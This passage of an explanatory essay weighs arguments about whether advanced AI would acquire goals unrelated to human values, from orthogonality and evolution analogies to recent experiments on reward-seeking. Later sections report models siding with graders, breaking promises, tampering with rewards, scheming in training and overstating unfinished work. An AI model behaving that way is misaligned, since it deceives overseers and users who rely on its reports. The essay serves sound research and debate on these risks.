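Häggström's reply would fail if some standard of comparison applied to the AI whatever its goal was. Moral realists believe that moral truths provide such a standard, because they hold regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, add that a sufficiently rational agent would recognise these truths and act on them.

Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires three disputed claims to be true: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. The paperclip ethicist already knows whatever moral truths there are, so the only remaining question is whether that knowledge would make it stop.

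David Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom notes that this would support his own thesis but says that he doesn't need it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them. A machine might also be superb at planning without ever forming moral beliefs that motivate it.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man might still be excellent at planning, including scheduling his painful operations for Tuesdays.

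A follower of Kant could say that anyone unmoved by a moral truth hasn't fully understood it. On this view, the paperclip ethicist couldn't exist. But this wouldn't make humans any safer, because an AI without this fuller understanding could still be better than any human at engineering and strategy. To rule out the paperclip maximiser, the realist would have to show that no agent can become that good at engineering and strategy without also becoming morally good, and none of the arguments above shows this.

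Even an AI that obeyed the true morality might kill everyone. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to turn all available matter, including us, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Humans would die, but the future would be as good as possible by that morality. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which nearly the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and humans keep the Milky Way.

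### Would intelligence itself become the goal?

The British philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis without claiming that intelligence leads to kindness. He thinks the usual instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, are the only final goals that last, and that the greatest of them is the growth of intelligence. He imagines Gandhi deciding whether to take a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, since we have no better guide to what is right than intelligence. But Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent. The paperclip ethicist could do the same, and it would choose whichever upgrade it expected to produce the most paperclips.

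*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's view into an argument about competition. A paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improves. It also has to resist changes to its own motives that would make it more competitive. AIs that value intelligence directly don't have to do either, so they should eventually outcompete it.

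A leading figure in effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, made a similar claim in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He wrote that anyone who thinks an advanced AI could spread across the galaxy while spending most of its resources on useless objects doesn't understand intelligence.

He is right that an AI would fall behind if it spent resources on its goal too early. Suppose two AIs double whatever they reinvest in each round, and one of them spends 1% of its resources on paperclips every time. After 100 rounds it has only 37% as much as its rival. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would make none until further growth no longer increased the number it could eventually make. It could keep pace with its rival until then and convert everything afterwards. The 2026 essay accepts that a paperclip maximiser could seek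 knowledge and computing power as means. Its case therefore depends on how many resources the AI needs just to keep its goal, and it gives no figure for this. Storing a definition of "paperclip" and updating it occasionally seems to require little from an AI that can run an interstellar civilisation.

The essay also uses humans as evidence that intelligence transforms goals. Evolution gave us a desire for status, and we ended up with rockets and abstract mathematics. This suggests that goals broaden as intelligence increases, but not that they all lead to intelligence, since plenty of brilliant people mainly want to spend time with their grandchildren. One commenter doubts that competition favours intelligence so strongly, because ants are very successful without much of it.

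Selection also needs competitors, so an AI that had already defeated every rival could keep a stupid goal indefinitely. The essay calls this the real crux, but argues that even a sole ruler would need great intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own copies. That would give the ruler a reason to stay intelligent, but the ruler could still turn everything it didn't need for defence into paperclips.

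If Land is right, the paperclip ethicist loses because rivals outgrow it, and its knowledge of ethics makes no difference. Humans might not benefit from its defeat, since Land accepts that the winner could be utterly indifferent to their survival. Whether the winner's growing intelligence would be worth anything is a separate question.

### Goals that change with understanding

Taylor takes a position between Bostrom's and Land's. If goals were orthogonal to intelligence, they would stay the same as an agent became more intelligent. If they were "diagonal", Land's term, all agents would approach the same goals. Taylor calls them "oblique", meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

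One reason is that agents define their goals in terms of what they think the world contains. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind of roughly human intelligence, but a far more advanced mind might describe the world using unfamiliar physics in which nothing corresponds neatly to a paperclip. It would then have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating an old goal into a new description of the world.

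Another reason is mathematical. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

P(w) is the probability that the agent gives to each possible state of the world w, U(a, w) is how much it values the result of doing a in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. If we double the probabilities of some states and halve the values of their results, each product stays the same. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again divides every product by the same number, so the agent still makes the same choices. We therefore can't separate its beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. Since intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor doubts that values can stay unaffected by it. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others, because an agent might have one component that changes with reflection and another that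 doesn't, even if an observer couldn't tell them apart.

Human experience also suggests this. People who think hard about ethics often change their values, and Taylor gives the philosopher Peter Singer as an example. Taylor guesses that values are almost diagonal, only "3 degrees off", but admits that it isn't clear what question this number is an answer to.

On this view, the paperclip ethicist probably wouldn't keep its goal. As its understanding grew, the goal might turn into a desire for something no human has a word for. But the new goal needn't be any kinder or more valuable than the old one. In a comment on Taylor's post, Wei Dai pointed out that if superintelligences end up with different values, and only some of those values are acceptable to us, then which superintelligences we build matters as much as ever.

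Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Häggström that we could think of an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If Bostrom is right, a path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same place. Alternatively, there might be a moderate number of possible endpoints, each drawing in the paths that start near it. An AI's final goal would then depend on the goal it had when its training finished.

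## Would training give an AI a goal unrelated to human values?

Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI a goal that nobody chose. He and Nate Soares, president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argue this in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main evidence is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener that gives the body almost no energy, and who have sex with contraception.

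*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a longer version of the argument on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how this happens, starting with squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts because it feels an urge to, probably without knowing that the nuts will feed it in winter. A squirrel that wanted only to spread its genes, and stored nuts as part of a plan, might do the job better. (A few studies suggest that real squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hide.) But evolution could find an instinct much more easily than a brain that understands winter, eating and mating well enough to plan this way, and squirrels had to survive many winters before any animal had such a brain.

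Human taste has a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so they evolved to enjoy sweetness, which usually came with calories. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, and nutrition was only a means to having children. The proxy worked until people learned to make foods much sweeter than fruit, and later sweeteners without calories.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its score. Gradient descent strengthens whatever raises the score most easily, even if that is only loosely connected to what the developers intended. For example, if people rate a chatbot's answers, a chatbot that tries to help them and one that tries to make them *say* it helped will both get good ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's chatbots flatter their users because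 they have learned something closer to the second goal.

The same website's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, bright colours, or probably some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a far more intelligent AI that could do as it pleased.

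Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll to see how much people care about what evolution "trained" them for. Respondents had to imagine a stranger with supernatural powers who offers, for a dollar, to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children born next year, with the parents' consent. This is genetically equivalent to having tens of thousands of children. About 49% of more than 1,500 people said no, and when the price was $10,000, 30% said yes. The respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers on Twitter, and some may have distrusted the stranger, so he and Soares advise against taking the numbers very seriously.

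### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

In his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objected that its reasoning would count against any descendants who differed from us, human or not. He summarised the book as claiming that hardly anyone could have predicted the human taste for ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder, responding to this summary and not to the book, argued that all three were predictable.

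He argued that an animal with a limited brain needs a quick way to detect when it has achieved something useful, such as finding energy-rich food. This detector can check only a few features, and evolution will tune it to the distinctions that mattered at the time. Our ancestors rarely met anything that tasted like sugar and wasn't nutritious, so their detectors never had to distinguish the two. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that a good enough imitation of sugar would fool them.

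Lieder thinks developers could apply the same reasoning to AI. They could look for distinctions that a system never had to make in training and predict where it would go wrong. Then they could correct the errors or keep the system away from situations where the errors would do harm, much as governments ban addictive drugs that imitate the brain's own signals.

Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that this works for sucralose but not for the peacock's tail, and even less for poetry, comedy, monasticism or philosophy. It is hard to identify a detector that monasticism fools, for example. Grunewald suggested that we might learn from Lieder's account that errors are very likely but not which ones to expect, and a developer would need to know which.

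Yudkowsky's claim about ice cream is narrower than Hanson's summary. He says that aliens who knew what nutrients our ancestors needed would expect us to like something fatty, sweet and salty, but might guess raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes a blogger serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt to fellow writers. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one liked them equally. Nobody gave the bear fat less than 7 out of 10. People who volunteer to eat bear fat are not a fair sample, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it isn't a popular treat in supermarkets. Other commenters answered that bears are much harder to farm than cows, and that the aliens could have worked this out too.

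So the aliens would have been roughly right about the kind of food, even though they got the product wrong. This matters because the second premise is that an AI's goal would have no reliable connection to human values, not just that its exact goal would be hard to predict. Most of what people want, including food, sex, friends and status, is fairly obviously connected to what helped their ancestors reproduce. If AI training goes the same way, we should expect goals recognisably related to the ones developers tried to instil.

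A goal can resemble the intended one in every situation that came up in training and still miss its point completely once new technology makes other options available. Sucralose, for example, tastes much like sugar, but someone who lived on it would starve. But as *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out, too much sugar makes people obese, and obesity harms health and fertility, so people who switch to sucralose move *closer* to what evolution selected for.

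### Is evolution the right comparison?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution had much less control over human minds than developers have over AI. Gradient descent changes the AI system directly, while evolution could change only the genome. The genome builds a brain, which then learns most of what it knows and wants from experience, and evolution could influence that learning only indirectly.

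Some critics think learning during a single human life is a closer comparison. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* compares the brain's built-in reward circuits to the training signal, and the values a person acquires while growing up to the goals of the trained AI. Like language models, brains start out partly random, learn by prediction and reward, and take in a lot of language. People usually come to care about many of the things that rewarded them, such as company and good food, so this comparison gives less reason to expect an alien goal.

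*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that nobody can choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Humiliating or cheating someone can feel good, and parents have to work against that. AI developers, like dog breeders, decide what to reward. They also have an advantage over breeders, because no genome contains anything like the idea of "what humans would want from a companion", whereas a language model can explain that idea in detail.

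Even so, superintelligent dogs probably wouldn't be safe, according to the essay. They might build a paradise for dogs, with artificial owners who loved them and played with them more than any human could, and have no further use for us. Breeders would have succeeded in making dogs love their owners, but the result would still be a disaster for the original owners. That future wouldn't obviously be worthless, though, since it would be full of happy dogs.

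*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more fundamentally that Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, never state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute, and that an analogy cannot substitute for evidence. This is fair if the evolution analogy is meant to establish how likely an alien goal is. But evolution is a powerful selection process that produced minds that don't want what it selected for, so it is good evidence that this can happen.

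### Counting goals

Another argument for the second premise, which doesn't rely on biology, is that far more goals would lead an AI to behave well in training than would match human values. Training will therefore probably produce a goal that doesn't match them, unless we have some reason to think it favours goals that do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument of this form in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to pass its tests. An AI that valued good behavior for its own sake would need a fairly specific goal, so there are "more" possible schemers.

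Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to get all 992 examples right and give any answers to the remaining questions has more than 430 million digits. The share of these ways that get even half of the remaining questions right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet real networks learn to add pairs of numbers they haven't seen.

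Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks scored nearly perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The numbers that define them were also very close to those of networks that had learned properly. Ordinary training passes close to solutions like these but reaches a good one, which in that experiment got 98.5% of new examples right.

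Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possibilities says nothing about their probabilities unless we know what training favours. A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 100 goals fit an AI's training equally well, and that only one of them is the goal its developers intended. If all 100 are equally likely, the chance of getting the intended goal is 1%. Now suppose that training favours simple goals, so that a goal becomes half as likely with every extra bit needed to describe it, and that the intended goal is ten bits shorter than each of the rest. It is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as any one of them:

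P(intended goal) = 1,024 / (1,024 + 99) ≈ 91%

With the same list of goals, the likely outcome has changed from almost certainly bad to probably good. If the intended goal were instead ten bits longer than the rest, its chance would fall to about 0.001%. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if what we want is simple in the terms the network uses.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the point with an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and you draw a straight line at random from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. It is 1/3 if you choose the two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose the line's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from the whole area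 of the circle. Similarly, choosing an AI's goal "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is chosen.

In the discussion below that essay, its author points out that of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Most would presumably produce blobs of brain tissue. But animals that intelligent usually do have legs, or are descended from animals that did, because selection made legs common. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that makes "doesn't kill us" common in the same way.

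### A better way to count

Some defenders of the counting argument accept the arithmetic example and say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and many settings of them can produce the same behaviour. Simple patterns of behaviour correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Someone who counts settings would therefore expect networks to learn addition, as they do. The AI researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth both defended a corrected argument in reply to Belrose and Pope. The defenders claim that human values would still take up only a tiny share of the possibilities under any reasonable way of counting.

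A wrong goal can also be harder to detect than a failure to add. Developers can see that a network hasn't learned addition because it gets new sums wrong. But a network with the wrong goal may make no errors if it is intelligent enough to understand that it is in training and that good behaviour will help it later. Developers then can't distinguish it from a network with the right goal by testing it. Deep learning's success at arithmetic is therefore weaker evidence about goals than Belrose and Pope suggest, though it does show that "most possibilities are bad" is not enough of an argument by itself.

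Belrose and Pope also reply that an AI may have no definite goal hidden behind its behaviour. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly every small black dot in its pond is a fly, so does it want flies or black dots? Belrose and Pope say that the question has no precise answer, and that this didn't matter for evolution, which only selected frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet. On this view, training an AI is easier than pessimists think, because developers can aim for good behaviour without worrying that a hidden inner goal might be wrong.

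This works as long as the frog stays in the pond. If someone throws it small black pellets, it will either eat them or not, however we describe its wants. A superintelligent AI would be in situations that nobody could have included in its training, partly because it would have created them itself. Belrose and Pope list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the major open questions for their view.

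A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* used invented numbers to illustrate how someone who accepts counting arguments might reason. The chance that a *random* superintelligent network would be friendly might be one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Learning to predict human text might raise it to around 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. Even this defender of counting arguments thought that answering the question is almost entirely a matter of finding out what training does.

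### Prediction, search and kindness

John David Pressman, a writer on AI who doubts that the first powerful AIs will be paperclip maximisers, has tried to put the case for them into modern terms. His version concerns kindness, and it uses the parts from which engineers might actually build a powerful AI:

1. Humans are kind because of how they evolved, and AIs have no such history.
2. A powerful AI would combine *prediction* and *search*. Prediction is what a language model does when it works out what comes next. Search is what a chess program does when it looks ahead through possible moves and picks the line that scores best.
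3. Prediction contains no kindness. Today's language models are kind because of the text and feedback that developers gave them, and developers can also train unkind ones.
4. Search contains no kindness either, as chess programs show.
5. Search can overrule a kind predictor. The predictor may consider a cruel plan very unlikely, but a thorough enough search will still find it and choose it if it scores well.
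6. Greater intelligence comes largely from deeper search, and deeper search exploits flaws in the way the AI represents its goal.

The last step is what turns an ordinary mistake into paperclips. Suppose that a scoring rule is sensible except that it gives an absurdly high score to one plan in a million. If the AI considers N plans chosen at random, its chance of finding a flawed one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

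With ten plans, the chance is about 0.001%, and the flaw hardly matters. With ten million, it is more than 99.99%, and the AI will choose a flawed plan because nothing else scores as high. A rule that gave good results in a weak AI would therefore give nonsense in a strong one. Pressman saw a small version of this problem when he trained an agent with a language model as the judge. The agent learned to fill its output with the word "yes", which led the judge to answer "yes" to any question about whether the agent had succeeded.

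To prevent this, he argues, developers would have to measure how hard an AI is searching and how much it can search before its goal becomes unreliable, and make it stop before that point. The AI would then have to improve its understanding of the goal before continuing. He knows of no plausible plan for doing this that has attracted wide attention.

Belrose and Pope expect deep search to fail less dangerously. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes plans for an operation and another network estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, they think it would choose something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They think it wouldn't choose to blackmail the hospital, because nothing in past records would have taught the second network to give blackmail an especially good score.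 Their argument seems right for a system that ranks written proposals by their resemblance to old ones. It is less reassuring about an AI that is scored on the results of its actions, since blackmail may work.

### Do AIs already share our concepts?

Pressman gives two main reasons for doubting the conclusion of the case he restated. One is that different AI models represent the world in similar ways. Researchers have translated between the internal codes of different language models without any matching examples, which would be impossible if the codes had nothing in common. Pressman takes this to mean that models trained on data about the same world arrive at similar concepts, whereas Yudkowsky once wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than you have with a petunia.

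He is similarly encouraged by research on *adversarial examples*, images with a little added noise that makes a network mistake, say, an apple for a dog. To fool a network trained with newer methods, an attacker has to change the image in ways that make sense to humans. A handwritten digit, for example, must start to look like a different digit before the network misreads it. People had taken earlier adversarial examples as proof that networks see nothing like what we see.

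Pressman's readers raised good objections. The translation experiments used small models, and the match was imperfect. Even with the newer methods, a modest deliberate search still finds features that no human would use, which is the sort of flaw step 6 is about. Most importantly, models converge when they learn to predict the same data, but developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. Pressman agrees that this should make us less confident that future AIs will think in similar ways.

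Pressman's other reason concerns when an AI comes to understand human concepts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined programmers who tell an AI to make people happy and get a world of endlessly repeated, drugged bliss. The AI understands that they didn't mean this, but by then its goal is fixed. As Pressman reads it, programmers in 2014 had no way to put a concept like happiness into a computer, so they would have had to use a crude substitute and wait for a superintelligence to understand the real thing. Language models already have a rich concept of happiness, long before they are powerful enough to resist correction, so developers could in principle use that concept when they set the goal.

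Several readers replied that Bostrom had always expected the AI to understand, and that the hard part was making it care. Nobody can yet extract an exact concept of human values from one model and make it another model's goal. Pressman accepts that simply rewarding an AI for whatever a language model approves of would go badly, as his own agent showed. He claims that a problem nobody knew how to approach has become a difficult engineering problem.

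He also concedes that shared concepts don't determine an AI's goal, since two AIs could describe the universe in identical terms and use that description for opposite purposes. His evidence is best read as showing what training makes easy. In the earlier example with 100 goals, the result depended on how long a description the intended goal needed. If a network already has a concept of human welfare, a goal that refers to it needs only a short description. But a goal that refers to human approval also needs only a short description, and many training signals fit approval better.

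### What reward does

In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that using rewards to change an AI's behaviour in training doesn't make reward something the AI is trying to get. An AI that did want rewards might seize control of whatever computer records them, and use the rest of the world's resources to protect it.

One of the simplest reinforcement learning methods shows what he means. After the AI takes an action, the method changes the network's parameters by

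change = α × R × g

Here R is the reward, α is a small fixed number that sets the step size, and g is the direction of change that would make the action more likely next time. Reward appears only as a multiplier. If a robot gets a high R after picking up a can, it becomes more likely to pick up cans, and whatever thoughts led it to do so become stronger. Those thoughts might be about cans, tidy rooms or its owner's face, and they need not be about R, which the network may never observe.

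*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the breeding of dogs, which adapted to the homes humans gave them and didn't acquire a general drive to spread their genes. On this view, complaining that humans don't try to maximise their descendants is like complaining that an AI doesn't try to maximise its reward, which no developer wanted it to do.

Turner's claim fits the evolution analogy better than either side tends to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that minds don't come to want what training scored. They infer that the AI's goals will be strange, while Turner's followers infer that the goals will depend on what the AI was doing and thinking when it was rewarded, which developers can influence. If Turner is right, developers could still get a bad AI from a perfect scoring rule, or a good one from a slightly faulty rule.

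Pressman worries more about reward. He thinks that any AI that plans far ahead and judges its plans by expected reward will discover that tampering with the record is easier than doing the work. Turner could answer that an AI needn't judge its plans that way, and Pressman's own solution relies on a similar idea. Most people know heroin would feel extremely good and could plan to get some, but they don't, because they learned to fear it before they tried it. Pressman wants AIs to learn early to dislike cheating in a similar way, on tasks whose results developers can check. He says that blocking each crude trick as it appears only delays the problem, and that the AI has to acquire the dislike before it can find tricks nobody would catch.

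## What current models show about the goals that training produces

Experiments can now help show whether training makes an AI want reward. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training, so researchers can compare an early copy with a late one. They can also teach a model something false and see how its behaviour changes.

These experiments bear on the second premise, that training would give an AI a goal unrelated to human values. Today's models might have values broadly like ours, a single narrow objective such as reward, or a loose mixture of habits that happened to score well in training. A narrow objective would support the premise most directly, while a mixture of habits would leave it unsettled, because more training could combine the habits into a goal that nobody has seen yet.

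### Taking the grader's side

A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to get high scores will write the same good program, as long as the *grader*, the automatic process that scores their work, rewards good programs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing that belief and observing the model's behaviour.

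The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a language model write thousands of fake news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, the grader prefers programs with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In another set, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership liked, never how AIs behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

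gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader likes them and the leadership doesn't) − (rate when the leadership likes them and the grader doesn't)

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and 100 percentage points for one that always obeyed the grader. Telling a model what the grader likes works less well, because capable models often recognise that they are being tested. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

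Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When neither party was the grader, how much the checkpoints favored one over the other changed much less. Later checkpoints had therefore become more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

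The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the fake documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

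The 9% matters as much as the 87% because it shows that the late checkpoint did not have lying as a fixed goal. It mostly kept its promises when it expected honesty to score well. Its good behaviour was connected to human values only through the grader, so that connection is only as reliable as the grader.

To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had trained two models to cheat for reward. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in the one based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The method also usually identified the right party in models trained to please users, graders or the leadership, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

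The result may not hold for every model. Even in o3, the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the increase. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

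Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from another company, Anthropic, which studied its model Claude Fable 5. As training went on, the model increasingly distinguished internally between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that weren't. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Turner was right that a network need not represent reward internally, but some recent models evidently do represent the grader.

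### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Working out what the grader wants helps a model on almost any task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind of test.

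A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that training lasts 1,000 rounds and that each round makes any strategy that works in it 2% stronger. Reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than an ordinary habit. If all 1,000 rounds use the same task, the habit and reward-seeking grow equally, and reward-seeking remains a million times weaker. If the rounds are divided equally among ten tasks, each needing its own habit, each habit grows for only 100 rounds, while reward-seeking grows for all 1,000:

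reward-seeking ÷ one habit = (0.000001 × 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰) / 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55

Reward-seeking is now 55 times as strong as any of the habits. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a more careful toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

But the same arithmetic favours any motive that works on every task, including a sincere wish to do what the developers intended. Variety in the tasks alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over that wish, but grading mistakes do, because a reward-seeker exploits them and a sincere helper doesn't. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games, each with an undisclosed loophole, such as a chance for models to tamper with the reward or grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes.

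Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do about equally well in training, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Developers can also make training more likely to produce a model that sincerely wants to follow instructions. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable, so that a model with this motive can score as well as one that wants reward.

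### Is reward an arbitrary objective?

Reward-seeking is the closest thing to an arbitrary objective in current models. If a powerful AI wanted only a high score, the result could be as worthless as a galaxy of paperclips. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured is far less extreme.

Their definition covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means, perhaps to avoid being retrained. In the second case, the model has some other final goal, which the experiment doesn't reveal and which might be better or worse than reward.

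The experiments also concern choices within a single task. Wanting this program to pass its tests is very different from wanting as many passed tests as possible for the rest of time. Many students work for grades and lose interest in them after graduating. For a model to pursue reward the way the hypothetical AI pursues paperclips, it would have to care about reward beyond the current task, and the experiments weren't designed to test for that.

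### A mixture of habits

The everyday misbehaviour of current models looks messier than the pursuit of a single goal. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described what happened when one researcher gave long, difficult projects mainly to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early and said they had finished. They skipped the parts that were hard to do and hard to check, then produced long lists of achievements. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper's results and run some extra tests, it often left out substantial parts and didn't mention this in its write-up.

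Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but some write-ups misled the reviewer, occasionally even when it was looking for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. A human colleague who acted like this would seem "pathologically dishonest". But the models usually admitted the truth when the researcher asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, and the researcher saw no clear, deliberate lies.

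The post calls this pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to make work look successful at the expense of other aims. It attributes much of the behaviour to "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than to a coherent hostile goal or deliberate sabotage. The tendency probably arose because graders can't easily check difficult work, so training has rewarded work that looks good.

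This is one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The researcher saw a roughly 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year and a roughly 45% chance that they would be almost gone, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has a higher opinion of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he considered most of them "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those that a typical human would reach, though it was close. He was still very worried about future models. Hubinger and the Redwood researcher disagree about how well today's models behave, but neither describes anything like a paperclip maximiser.

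The habits could still become dangerous even if the AI never came to hate people or want paperclips. According to Redwood Research, if developers judge an AI by results months later, training may reward tampering that lasts for months. The AI's idea of success would then grow broader and more long-term, until taking control of the people who judge it became the surest way to look successful. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current misbehaviour is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles what motives of this kind would produce.

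### What models say they prefer

Asking models what they want gives a tidier picture. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped, and then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Their formula for the probability that a model prefers x to y is

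P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an event's average utility for the model, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a difference into a probability. If two events differ by 1 in μ and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose the one with the higher μ 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would give cycles in 25% of trios. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

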